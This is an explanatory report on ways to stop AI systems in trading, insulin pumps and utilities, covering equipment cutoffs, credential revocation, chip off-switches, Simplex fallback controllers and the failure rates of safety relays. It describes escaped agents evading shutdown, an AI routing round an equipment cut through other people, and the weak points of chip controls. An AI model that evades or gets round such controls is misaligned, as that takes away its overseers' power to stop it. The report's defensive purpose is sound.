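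Hardware alone can't identify the AI. A breaker carries current in the same way whether it powers an AI model or a payroll system. Chips that run AI can also run scientific simulations, and a single AI server may be handling requests from hundreds of customers when only one has a problem.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) looked at whether inspectors could work out what chips are doing from outside signs such as power consumption. They judged this likely to be difficult when a government is trying to hide the work. It becomes more feasible if inspectors get temporary access to the code, because they can then record the signs that known programs produce and compare them with those from the chips under inspection.

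Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the flow of data between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to everything else. They could still answer text requests efficiently but could not help much with a large training run spread across many groups. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists such limits alongside chip kill switches as possible controls for data centres. The data limits would not stop a trading agent or a plant controller, because an agent in service mostly does the kind of work they allow.

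An organisation with its own servers has an easier solution. It can put the AI on separate machines with their own power circuit and network cable, and label both so that staff know which breaker to switch off and which cable to unplug.

### Chips, network and credentials

A large model usually runs across several chips, so switching off one of them may be enough to crash that copy of the model. The operator then has to keep the cluster from restarting it on spare chips. Unlike a building's breaker, a chip-level switch could in principle still work after someone moves the hardware, but this depends on what the manufacturer puts inside the chip.

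Disconnecting the network leaves the AI running but unable to reach anything outside. For a single server with one or two cables, this is cheap and effective. It also preserves the contents of the server's memory, which a power cut would erase and which investigators may need. Disconnection gets harder as the number of network paths grows, because one forgotten wireless modem or supplier's maintenance line is enough to keep the AI connected.

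Revoking credentials has the opposite strengths. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes tools that cancel an agent's keys and isolate it from the rest of an organisation's systems, wherever it is running, but warns that they can disrupt legitimate work. These tools are nearly always software, as is much of what lawmakers are considering. DW describes the proposed AI Kill Switch Act as disabling or throttling technical processes rather than throwing a physical switch.

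A credential cut can have a hardware component. An organisation can store the secret key that signs its payments in a tamper-resistant device and require that signature for every payment. If someone unplugs the device, the AI cannot sign anything new with that key, even if it controls every other computer in the building. This works only if no copy of the key exists elsewhere, and it does not cancel payments the device has already signed.

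Access cuts can also be very broad. According to Lawfare, in 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, including at allied institutions, and later reversed the order. A hospital abroad could have lost a working system because of a dispute unrelated to how its AI behaved.

### The link between the AI and the equipment

In trading, medicine and utilities, it is also possible to cut the link that carries the AI's commands to an exchange, pump or valve. The ladder from Colgan and colleagues doesn't include this option because it deals with an agent loose on other people's computers. But in the three running cases, people know in advance what they need to protect.

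A relay on the last part of the control line to a water valve blocks commands from every copy of the AI that operates the valve, including copies that nobody has found. It works whether the AI runs in the utility's basement, in a distant data centre or in five regions at once, because every command must pass through the relay to reach the valve. The utility owns the relay, so it can cut the line without the developer's cooperation or a court order. If the sensors use a separate line, operators can still see the tank levels after the cut.

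This argument mostly holds for these sectors, but it depends on how engineers have built the rest of the system.

Commands must have only one route to the equipment, or every route must have a switch. A second control server or a maintenance connection would let commands bypass a single switch. Engineers at a large utility may prefer to put one switch where the AI's server joins the control network, because this is quicker to install and test than a switch at each of several hundred pumping stations. However, the central switch protects only against commands that pass through it.

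Commands sent before the cut can also stay in effect after it. If the AI sends a pumping station its schedule for the next 24 hours at midnight and an operator opens the relay at 9 a.m., the station still has 15 hours of the AI's instructions to follow. The switch therefore has to block new commands and make the station change to settings that the AI did not write.

Similarly, in trading, a broker that unplugs its own line to the exchange stops new orders but also loses that route for cancelling old ones. It is better to place the block at the order gateway, the system that passes orders from the broker to the exchange, or on the exchange's side of the connection. There, the block can reject new orders from the agent while still accepting cancellations and a human trader's orders. This selective block is software, so a broker can keep a physical disconnect in reserve in case the gateway fails.

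An insulin pump may have no accessible link to cut, because the dosing algorithm and the motor controls can sit in the same sealed case. The manufacturer then has to build in a separate path that lets a preset programme run the motor without the algorithm, since a patient cannot add one later.

The main limit of an equipment cut is that the agent can still act through other channels. An AI that has lost its connection to a valve could email a technician and ask them to open it by hand. In the example from Colgan and colleagues, a hospital that isolated its pumps would protect its patients, but the agent could go on taking money from the hospital and everyone else. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face involved no pump or valve that could be disconnected. Axios reports that researchers do not yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them, and disconnecting a water valve would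 not show that they can.

How much this matters depends on what else the AI can do. An insulin algorithm has no email or bank account, so cutting it off from the pump motor removes nearly all its power to cause harm. A general-purpose agent with a web browser and a company login could still do harm after it is cut off from equipment. The cheapest protection is to keep such access away from any AI that controls equipment, but that may be hard to sustain, because an AI that starts with control of a few valves may soon be given a login to the maintenance system. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks.

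### Choosing for the three cases

In all three cases, operators should first cut the AI off at the equipment, because this is fast and leaves the most working. They should then cut its credentials or network access to block its other channels. They should cut power last, and only to the machines that run the AI.

| Decision | AI trading agent | Insulin pump | Utility breakers and valves |
|---|---|---|---|
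| What must stop | New orders from the agent | Doses chosen by the algorithm | Commands from the AI |
| First cut | Order gateway, at the broker or exchange | Path from the algorithm to the motor controls | Link from the AI's server to the plant's controllers |
| Who can make it | Broker or exchange | Patient or clinician, if the manufacturer has built it in | Control room staff |
| What must keep working | Cancellations and orders from a person | Basal insulin at a preset rate, or a separate supply if the pump has no manual mode | Sensors, displays and conventional controls |
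| Next cut | The agent's credentials, starting with the trading account | Any phone or remote connection that can change doses | The AI's credentials and outside network connections |
| Use of a power cut | Only on the agent's own machines, once someone is managing the orders | Never on the pump as a way of stopping the algorithm | Only on the AI's own servers, once the fallback controller is running |
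| What remains to deal with | Shares or contracts the agent has already bought | Insulin the pump has already delivered | Breakers and valves in the positions the AI left them |

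## Building an off-switch into AI chips

Disconnecting an AI from a valve or an exchange does not stop a copy of it from running on chips that nobody can find. An off-switch inside the chip would go wherever the chip goes. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) sets out a detailed design for putting such a switch in AI accelerators, the specialised processors that data centres use to run large models. The design is mainly meant to stop thieves, smugglers or secret projects from using 10,000 or more of these chips without permission.

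Nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place, especially if the building is shielded and has no internet connection. Petrie therefore uses a dead-man's switch, which stops the chip if the people in charge don't renew its permission to run.

### How a chip gets permission to run

Small circuits called security blocks, spread across the chip, check for permission. Each block works independently and follows the same steps:

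1. The block generates a random number that it will use only once.
2. The chip's owner passes this number to an authoriser, such as a regulator or a group of governments.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs the number with a secret key. The result is a licence that works only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has built into the circuit. A public key can confirm a signature but cannot create one, so a thief who takes the chip apart finds nothing that would help to forge a licence.
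5. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
6. Each operation that the block performs uses up one unit. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops working.

The block has to perform a function that the chip needs to work. For example, it might add numbers, or send data left or right depending on the first digit of its address. Suppose each licence allows 1,000 operations and a new one arrives after the block has performed 600. The remaining allowance rises from 400 to 1,400. If no further licence arrives, the block stops working after those 1,400 operations, and the calculations that depend on it fail.

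The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. With 10,000 blocks on each of a million chips, and two licences per block per day, an authoriser would sign about 36 trillion licences in five years. The random number has 128 bits, which gives about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so the chance that a new number matches an old one is about 1 in 10²⁵.

Because the allowance is a number of operations, the authoriser cannot know exactly when a chip will stop. A licence that covers two days of work at full speed lasts 20 days on a chip running at a tenth of that speed. If a chip goes missing, the authoriser knows that it has not signed another licence for the chip, but it has no proof that the chip has stopped.

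The allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so nobody can get round an expired licence by restarting the machine. But after a power cut, a hospital would also need new licences before its AI could run again, possibly while its internet connection was still down.

### Why the design uses thousands of blocks

Putting thousands of security blocks on a chip instead of one means an attacker has to get past many circuits without damaging the chip's working parts. Petrie suggests placing the security circuits right beside the logic they control, which makes tampering riskier, and using several different designs so that one flaw does not let an attacker bypass them all.

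The blocks would take up little space. Checking a signature takes roughly 9,000 logic gates, or about 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie rounds this up to 40,000 for a whole block. For the H100, an AI chip with 80 billion transistors made by Nvidia, the calculation is:

**10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors**

**400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%**

This is a good estimate of the area but not of the engineering work. Petrie acknowledges that thousands of extra blocks could complicate the chip's layout, and that a flaw in them could stop legitimate work. The chip also has to send its random numbers out of the building. At 16 bytes each, 10,000 numbers make a small file of 160 kilobytes per renewal, but the operator of a data centre with no outside connection may not want to let any data out.

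### Firmware and guarded processors

Putting the permission check in firmware, the basic software stored on the chip, would be quicker. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the general method, called offline licensing. A licence acts as a temporary password that unlocks a certain amount of work, after which the chip shuts down or slows until its operator gets another. In a version from the research organisation RAND, the chip drops to 1% of its normal performance, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

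Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, estimated that existing chips could support offline licensing within a year if they had three fairly common features: a check that the firmware is genuine, a block on returning to older versions, and secure memory that keeps its contents without power. Firmware is software, so this is a hardware kill switch only if the AI cannot change the firmware. The first two features help prevent that, but an expert with physical access to the chip might still defeat the single check.

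A third approach uses a separate processor to oversee the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a design called FlexHEG, which seals each AI chip, or a group of chips, in a tamper-proof case with a "guarantee processor". This processor can encrypt the data leaving the chip and certify what the chip has done. If the chip's owner or a regulator wants, the processor can also enforce rules, such as making the chip stop when a licence runs out.

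If someone tries to open the case, a separate circuit erases the secret keys and can also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses inside it. The designers kept this circuit apart from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. This is sensible because a false alarm that pauses a chip does much less harm than one that destroys it.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that the guarantee processor should have a reliable clock, so that a licence could expire at a set time. Petrie's blocks cannot ensure this because they count only operations. The paper also suggests certifying the processor like the secure devices that banks and others use to store cryptographic keys.

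Ansari considers one guarded processor easier to protect physically than thousands of exposed blocks, but it creates a single point of failure. It might also slow the chip, since all data going in or out has to pass through that processor. Ansari notes that nobody has published a measurement of this effect.

### Slowing the chip down

An operator who only suspects a problem may hesitate to shut down a chip that other programs are using. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, looked for ways to slow the AI by degrees instead. They and two Princeton colleagues ran tests on a simulated Nvidia A100, a data centre chip from 2020.

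A language model first reads the whole prompt, which relies heavily on reusing data stored near the processor cores. It then writes the reply piece by piece, spending much of the time fetching data. The researchers reduced the size, speed and responsiveness of different parts of the chip's memory and lowered clock speeds. They chose four controls that slowed language models without disturbing other programs too much. In the table, the cache is a store of recently used data for the whole chip, while shared memory is a smaller store inside each core.

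| Control at its strongest tested setting | Speed lost while reading | Speed lost while writing |
|---|---|---|
| Cache cut to one eighth of its size | 80% | 3% |
| Cache delay increased eightfold | 3% | 80% |
| Cache response rate cut to one eighth | 66% | 19% |
| Shared memory access cut to one eighth | 63% | 17% |

Each control therefore causes the 80% loss in only one kind of work. Suppose a model normally spends two seconds reading and eight seconds writing. Shrinking the cache makes reading take five times as long and barely changes writing, so the total rises from 10 seconds to about 18. Increasing the cache delay mainly slows writing, and raises the total to about 42 seconds. An operator who does not know what the AI will do next would need both controls.

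The slowdown begins almost at once. The chip settles at its new speed about 5,000 clock cycles after shared memory is restricted, or about 80,000 cycles after the cache is shrunk. The cache takes longer because data already in the closed part stays usable until other data replaces it. At the A100's speed of 1.41 billion cycles a second, these times are roughly 4 and 57 millionths of a second. The paper gives the longer time as about 50 milliseconds, which doesn't match its own cycle count.

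Ma and Forzani also ran six ordinary programs, including scientific and graphics software. The memory controls slowed these much less than they slowed the language model, except for one scientific program that relies on shared memory. Switching off processor cores slowed nearly everything.

These results are promising, but they come from a simulator. Only a physical chip can show whether the new circuits work at full speed, whether manufacturing faults set them off by mistake, and whether the trigger is out of the AI's reach. The researchers expect similar results on newer chips but did not test them. They calculated their figures for whole models by adding up simulated times for separate calculations, so the effect on a busy service spread over many chips is also uncertain.

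The paper leaves detecting bad behaviour to other systems. It argues that an AI could not regain much speed by rewriting its software, because the test programs were already highly optimised. That is plausible, but the researchers did not have an AI try. A slowed AI also keeps running. A trading agent that normally takes one second to choose an order might take five, and the order could be just as bad.

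### How close these designs are to use

Ansari rated 20 hardware methods of controlling AI on a four-point scale of readiness. "Currently deployable" methods have at least a functional prototype. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" (research and development) are technically plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to being built.

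On this scale, off-switches inside chips and the technology for disabling chips remotely both require R&D. Ansari rates remote disabling as politically speculative because many countries would refuse to let someone else hold that power. Ansari also cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop such controls, and that new chips would then take years to replace those in service.

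The nearest thing to a prototype is a switch described in a Princeton thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), which appeared a few days after Ansari's paper. The switch disables or slows a chip when it receives an encrypted message from an outside monitor, and it has no software interface that an AI could use to bypass it. It could act much sooner than an expiring licence, but blocking the message may prevent it from acting. A designer could fix that by having the monitor send a regular "all clear" and stopping the chip when the signal fails to arrive. The design is still several steps away from use in a commercial AI chip.

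| Design | Where the control is | What it does | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licensing | Basic software on the chip | Stops or slows the chip when a licence runs out | One check to defeat | Within a year on suitable chips, by Petrie's 2024 estimate |
| FlexHEG | Separate processor in a sealed case | Enforces chosen rules, which can include a stop | One processor to defeat, and a possible loss of speed | Requires R&D |
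| Security blocks | Thousands of circuits across the chip | Stop the chip when the allowance runs out | Needs a new chip, and the stop is slow | Requires R&D |
| Memory throttling | Circuits in the chip's memory system | Slows the AI | Does not stop it | Simulated only |

FlexHEG may be closer to ready than its rating suggests. Scher and Thiergart judged that companies could probably design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. But they concluded that most of the verification methods they reviewed needed years of research.

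### Objections to a switch in every chip

Nvidia opposes building kill switches into chips. Its *No Backdoors No Kill Switches No Spyware* argues that they create single points of failure that hostile parties could exploit. It compares them to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in access for the American government, in which researchers found serious flaws. Wccftech reports that Nvidia also said, in a statement about monitoring software that customers can choose to install, that its chips have no feature that would let the company or anyone else disable them remotely.

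Petrie's design addresses part of this objection, because breaking one block does not unlock the chip and the chip holds no secret that an attacker could use to produce a licence. However, the authoriser remains a single point of failure, since an attacker who took it over could refuse licences to every customer at once.

Nvidia makes an exception for optional software that the user controls, such as a feature for wiping a lost phone. A hospital or utility could apply the same principle to hardware by holding the key to its own chips. Nvidia's argument is therefore strong against a single authority that can disable chips worldwide, but much weaker against a switch that belongs to the organisation using the AI.

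**Losing the licence channel.** A cut cable or a failed licence server could shut down chips that are working properly. Petrie proposes issuing licences that last for days and arranging backup routes, such as a satellite link or a courier with a storage device. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests periodic renewal and inspections for sites that are often offline. These measures would reduce false stops but delay real ones. If the authoriser decides to stop a chip just after renewing a three-day licence, the chip can keep running for three days or more.

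**Stolen and lost keys.** A thief who obtained the authoriser's secret key could produce unlimited licences. Petrie recommends keeping keys in secure hardware, requiring several independent parties to sign, and using different keys for different batches of chips. Using different keys is especially important because the matching public key is part of the circuit and can't be replaced on chips already in use, so a stolen key would permanently unlock its whole batch. Losing every copy of a key would permanently disable the batch, so Petrie also recommends keeping backups in several places.

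Some designs, including Forzani's switch, use encryption in which the monitor and the chip hold the same secret key. Someone who extracted the key from one chip could forge commands to that chip and any others that shared the key. Giving each chip its own key would limit the damage, but the monitor would then have to protect a long list of keys. Petrie's main design avoids the problem by storing only a public key on the chip.

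**Distrust in other countries.** A government that buys foreign chips may fear that the seller's government will switch them off during a dispute. This fear is reasonable, because the American government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models in 2026. China already objects to milder controls, and denounced a set of American chip bills in July 2026 (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

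One proposed remedy is to require several governments to approve before anyone can disable chips. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail, and choosing its members would be difficult. Petrie suggests that auditors take apart a sample of finished chips. This could show buyers that the switch contains nothing hidden, but it would not reassure them about how the authoriser might behave.

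Determined opponents could also keep using chips made before the controls existed. *The Open-Weight Paradox* accepts this and argues that controls should be judged by whether they make evasion much harder than it is now. That standard is fair for a policy against smuggling but too low for a safety switch in a water plant, which has to work every time.

### What Congress is considering

American chip-security bills deal mainly with locating chips, which is easier than shutting them off. The first draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would give the Commerce Secretary 180 days after enactment to require a way to verify the location of certain exported chips. Companies might meet such a requirement through inspections, written statements or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite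 Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said in November that Nvidia representatives had privately told him they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

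A trusted server can limit where a chip might be by sending it a coded question and timing the answer, because no signal travels faster than light. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location. Ansari rates the software version of this method as near-term, and describes a proposal to disable chips that cannot prove their location. A tracking law would not by itself require disabling chips, but it could support some of the groundwork.

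In early December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated text on 8 December, when the bill was not yet law. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote on it that week. The chip measures are about smuggling and exports to China, and location tracking would not give a hospital or a broker any way to stop an AI.

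### Whether a chip switch suits the three cases

A licence that lasts for days expires far too late to stop a bad order, dose or valve command. The faulty router at Knight Capital did its damage in 45 minutes, and a two-day licence lasts 64 times as long. In the earlier tank example, detection, an automatic decision and closing the valve take 26 of the 60 seconds available, leaving 34 seconds for the switch to act. A two-day licence could let the AI run for more than 170,000 seconds.

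Many systems in these sectors do not use AI accelerators. An insulin pump's dosing algorithm can run on the pump's own small processor, and much of the automation in a power or water plant runs on ordinary industrial computers. A law that required off-switches only in advanced AI chips would not cover these systems.

A trading agent is more likely to depend on a large model in a data centre, where the broker usually shares chips it doesn't own. Withholding the chips' licences could cut off hundreds of other customers. Blocking the agent's orders at the gateway is faster and affects only the account with the problem.

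Chip switches would be more useful against stolen hardware or a developer that refuses to stop. Their value against an escaped agent is less certain. A company that does not know an agent is using its chips will keep renewing the licences. The authoriser could refuse every renewal in a region, which might eventually stop copies that nobody had found, but would also stop any hospital or utility system running on the same kinds of chip.

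An organisation with its own AI servers could try a local version, keeping the signing key in a device on site and issuing licences that last only a few seconds. Turning a physical key in the control room would then soon stop the chips. This would avoid the foreign authoriser and the long internet link, but it would need chips that can check a new licence every few seconds, and a brief fault in the signing device would cause a false stop.

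The designer would also have to make sure the chip stops cleanly. Security blocks may use up their allowances at different times, and a chip with only some of its circuits working might send a wrong command before it fails. A separate circuit should therefore block the chip's output as soon as any security block runs out. The plant's fallback controller would still need to take over.

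## Building the switch into plants and power grids

Factories and utilities have used hardware for decades to stop machines or take control away from faulty controllers. An engineer who wants to disconnect an AI from a pump can buy most of the parts from a catalogue. It is harder to decide when the switch should act and what should run the pump afterwards.

### Emergency stops and safety relays

The simplest of these devices is the red emergency-stop button on a machine. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), better known as ISO 13850, requires that a single human action trigger the stop in any operating mode. The stop must override everything else the machine is doing without interfering with protective functions such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. It must stay in force until someone resets it by hand, and the reset must not restart the machine. An irrevocable override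 needs to latch in the same way.

Under ISO 13850, designers must also make the stop safe enough that nobody has to consider its effects before pressing the button. This is demanding for an AI that runs part of a water system, because engineers must work out in advance whether stopping it could run a tank dry, so that an operator who suspects the AI doesn't have to. The standard does not apply to machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, and it does not let designers substitute the button for other safeguards.

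IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop. An emergency stop must use category 0 or 1.

| Stop category | What happens | At a pumping station |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motor goes off at once | The pump coasts to a halt |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, then loses power | The pump slows over a few minutes, then its supply opens |
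| 2 | The machine stops under control and keeps its power | The pump stands still, ready to restart |

None of these is the same as cutting off the AI, because the pump may need to keep running under another controller. A station therefore needs an emergency-stop button and an AI cutoff button that look different. Emergency-stop buttons are red on a yellow background, and according to Leuze, a maker of industrial sensors, people must be able to recognise them without thinking. If the AI cutoff looked the same, a worker with a sleeve caught in the pump might press it by mistake, and the pump could keep turning.

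A safety relay connects the button to the power supply. A typical one has two channels, meaning two separate circuits that can each stop the machine:

1. The button has two contacts, one for each channel. While both are closed, current holds two relays in the "run" position.
2. The relays' main contacts sit one after the other in the line that keeps the motor running, so opening either one stops it.
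3. Pressing the button cuts the current to both relays, and springs pull their contacts open. A power failure has the same effect.
4. If one contact has welded shut, the other still breaks the line.
5. A small monitoring contact, mechanically linked to each main contact, shows whether it opened. If it did not, the reset does not work until someone replaces the relay.

The monitoring in the last step matters as much as the second channel, because without it one relay could fail unnoticed and leave the station with a single working channel for years. The same arrangement can interrupt an AI's command line instead of a motor's supply, as long as the equipment switches to its fallback controller when the commands stop.

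### Safety instrumented systems

Unlike a button, which somebody must press, a safety instrumented system acts automatically, using sensors, logic and valves or breakers that are separate from normal control. At a pumping station, a float switch near the top of a tank might trip a relay that stops the pump, whether an AI, a person or a stuck valve caused the high water.

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety functions built from electrical and electronic parts, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants such as refineries. Both use safety integrity levels, or SILs. For a function that has to act no more than about once a year, SIL 1 allows a probability of failure on demand between 0.01 and 0.1. SIL 2 allows 0.001 to 0.01, SIL 3 allows 0.0001 to 0.001, and SIL 4 allows 0.00001 to 0.0001. For any of these ratings, the standards also require safeguards against design mistakes.

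This approach suits AI well because the safety system works without any insight into how the AI makes decisions. But it responds only to dangers that engineers have chosen to measure, and it tends to act late and bluntly. For example, a trip that stops the pump prevents a flood but leaves the town needing another source of water.

### Handing control to a simpler controller

The Simplex arrangement keeps the process running. According to Crenshaw (2008), the computer scientist Lui Sha described it in a 2001 paper as a way to combine two controllers so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which applies it to deep learning, lists three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one is in control. The safe controller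 only has to keep the process safe; as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises, it need not match everything the AI does.

A hypothetical station pumps water into a hilltop tank holding 1,000 cubic metres. The AI varies the pump's speed to use cheap electricity. The fallback controller is a basic level control that starts the pump when the tank is low and stops it when the tank is high. The monitor reads a level sensor once a minute and operates a relay that connects either the AI or the fallback to the pump. The AI has no connection to the relay or the monitor.

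The monitor must switch early enough for the fallback to recover. At full speed the pump adds 10 cubic metres a minute, and the fallback takes three minutes to slow it gently to a stop. If nobody is using water, the tank can gain:

- 10 cubic metres before the monitor's next reading
- 15 cubic metres while the pump slows, since its average rate is then half the maximum
- 20 cubic metres of apparent gain, because the sensor may read that much too low

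These add up to 45 cubic metres, so the monitor has to take over once the reading reaches 955.

The lower limit must be much further from the danger level. Suppose firefighters need 300 cubic metres in reserve, and evening demand can reach 12 cubic metres a minute for three hours. Even at full speed, the pump falls short of that demand by 2 cubic metres a minute. If the AI has left the pump off when the peak begins, the tank loses 12 cubic metres before the next reading and another 21 while the pump speeds up over three minutes. It loses another 352 over the remaining 176 minutes. Adding 20 for sensor error gives 405, so the monitor has to take over at 705 cubic metres just before the peak. If the limit were 300, the fallback would take over too late to protect the reserve during such a peak.

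Now suppose that the AI's forecast of demand has drifted and it runs the pump at full speed at two in the morning.

1. The level passes 955, and at its next reading the monitor disconnects the AI and connects the fallback.
2. The fallback slows the pump over three minutes, and the water stops rising below the rim.
3. The relay latches, and an alarm tells the control room that the fallback is in charge.
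4. The fallback keeps the town supplied, probably at a higher electricity cost.
5. An operator investigates, and reconnects the AI with a physical key once the cause is clear.

Some Simplex designs automatically return control to the original controller when the danger has passed. That suits a robot avoiding an obstacle, but here it would let a faulty AI repeatedly push the tank to its limit. The station should also have a manual cutoff for the AI, and a separate float switch near the tank's rim that stops the pump if the monitor or the fallback fails.

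The switching decision itself takes very little time. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) tested a Simplex design for mobile robots that adjusts its safe limits to the situation, much as the tank's lower limit depends on the time of day. Its decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, and the system stayed safe when the researchers introduced faults. A water tank changes far more slowly than a moving robot, so the monitor's calculation should be fast enough.

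The monitor needs the same protection from the AI as any other kill switch. If it is a program on the AI's server, it is only a soft pause. *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety* describes a stronger approach, which uses model-checking to check a design's possible states against safety rules and then generates the decision logic as a hardware design. After the Stuxnet computer worm showed that outsiders could attack systems such as power and water plants, Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012) proposed a version of Simplex in *S3A* to improve the security of these systems.

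Physical damage is a harder problem. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that the original design may fail when a fault changes the plant, because engineers designed the fallback for the undamaged one. If the main pipe bursts, the level control will respond to the falling tank level by pumping more water into the street. A second copy of the AI would also be a poor fallback, since both copies could make the same mistake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) cites such shared faults as a reason to use different algorithms or sensors instead of duplicates.

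### How often the switch will fail

A switch can break without anyone noticing until they need it. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure. Suppose that a single-channel switch has a rate λ of one such failure per million hours, and that staff test it once a year, so the test interval T is 8,760 hours. The chance that it breaks during the year is λT, or 0.00876. A failure can happen at any point in the year, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. The average probability of failure on demand is therefore:

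**λT / 2 = 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0044**

This figure is within the SIL 2 band. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that it can also be read as the average share of the test interval during which the function is unavailable, here about 38 hours a year. A utility with 200 such switches should still expect nearly two hidden failures every year.

A second channel helps because the switch then fails only if both channels fail. For two identical, independent channels, Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using FTA* gives λ²T²/3, or about 0.000026. Squaring 0.0044 gives too low an answer, because both channels are most likely to be broken late in the same test interval.

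Real channels are not fully independent. Water in a cabinet or a wiring mistake can disable both at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose that 10% of failures are of this kind. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, calculate this part much like a single channel's failures, but with only the shared fraction. For two channels, that gives:

- **Shared failures:** 0.1 × 0.0044 = 0.00044
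- **Independent failures:** 0.9² × 0.000026 = 0.00002
- **Total:** about 0.00046

The second channel makes the switch nearly ten times more reliable and moves it into the SIL 3 band. Shared failures now account for about 95% of the total, so a third identical channel would add almost no reliability. Using different types of relay or putting the relays in separate cabinets would help more. In nuclear plants, the main common-cause worry with digital controls is a software fault present in every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs, according to research cited in *GURU* (2026).

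All these figures assume that something has told the switch to act. Now suppose that the only trigger is an operator, who notices the trouble in time nine times out of ten. This figure is an assumption, and it could easily be worse at night or with only seconds to spare. The whole function fails if the operator misses the problem, or if the operator notices it and the switch does not work:

**0.1 + 0.9 × 0.00046 = 0.1004**

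| Switch | Switch fails on demand | Whole function fails, with the operator |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0044 | 0.1039 |
| Two channels | 0.00046 | 0.1004 |
| A perfect switch | 0 | 0.1000 |

The second channel prevents about 35 failures in every 10,000 emergencies, but the operator still misses 1,000 of those emergencies. A supplier could truthfully advertise a SIL 3 switch even though the protection as a whole would fail one time in ten.

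Better detection helps far more. If an automatic sensor with the same failure probability as one channel triggers the two-channel switch, the whole function fails with a probability of about 0.0044 + 0.00046, or about once in 200 emergencies. That is about 20 times better than relying on the operator, but only for dangers that the sensor measures. An AI might wear out a pump by starting and stopping it hundreds of times a day without pushing the tank past a limit. Detecting that would take another sensor, such as a counter on the pump's starter, or a person who notices the noise.

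The formulas also cover only random failures, not an engineer setting the wrong limit or attackers disabling the safety system.

### When "off" is unsafe

In a power grid, generation has to match demand from one second to the next. If a kill switch disconnects generators along with the AI that controls them, the remaining machines slow down and the grid's frequency falls. Suppose that an island grid is supplying 1,000 MW and the spinning generators still connected hold 4,000 megajoules of energy. If the grid suddenly loses 100 MW of generation, the frequency at first falls by:

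**100 × 60 / (2 × 4,000) = 0.75 hertz per second**

The switch should leave the generators connected, with their conventional speed controls in charge. If it disconnected them, and protective relays start disconnecting customers at 59.5 hertz, the first homes would lose power in about two-thirds of a second unless batteries or other generators responded sooner. No operator could correct the mistake in that time.

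Some cooling pumps also need to keep running after a shutdown. A nuclear reactor that produces 3,000 MW of heat at full power still produces roughly 200 MW just after it shuts down, because radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying. Shutting down the reactor is safe only if something continues to remove that heat. Many chemical processes also need cooling or stirring after the operator stops adding ingredients.

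Stopping too fast can do damage even in a water network. If a valve slams shut on flowing water, the pressure rises by the water's density times the speed of the pressure wave times the change in the water's speed. For water moving at 1.5 metres a second, with a density of 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre and a wave speed of 1,000 metres a second, the rise is 1.5 million pascals, about 15 times atmospheric pressure, which could burst an old pipe. In a three-kilometre pipe, the wave takes six seconds to travel to the far end and back, so the valve has to close over much longer than that to avoid the full surge.

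### The stalled taxis in San Francisco

In a well-documented example of an unsafe stop, some driverless taxis in San Francisco stopped and waited for remote help on 20 December 2025, after a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. Their operator, Waymo, had designed them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some first requested confirmation from a remote worker that it was safe to proceed, and stayed where they were until somebody replied.

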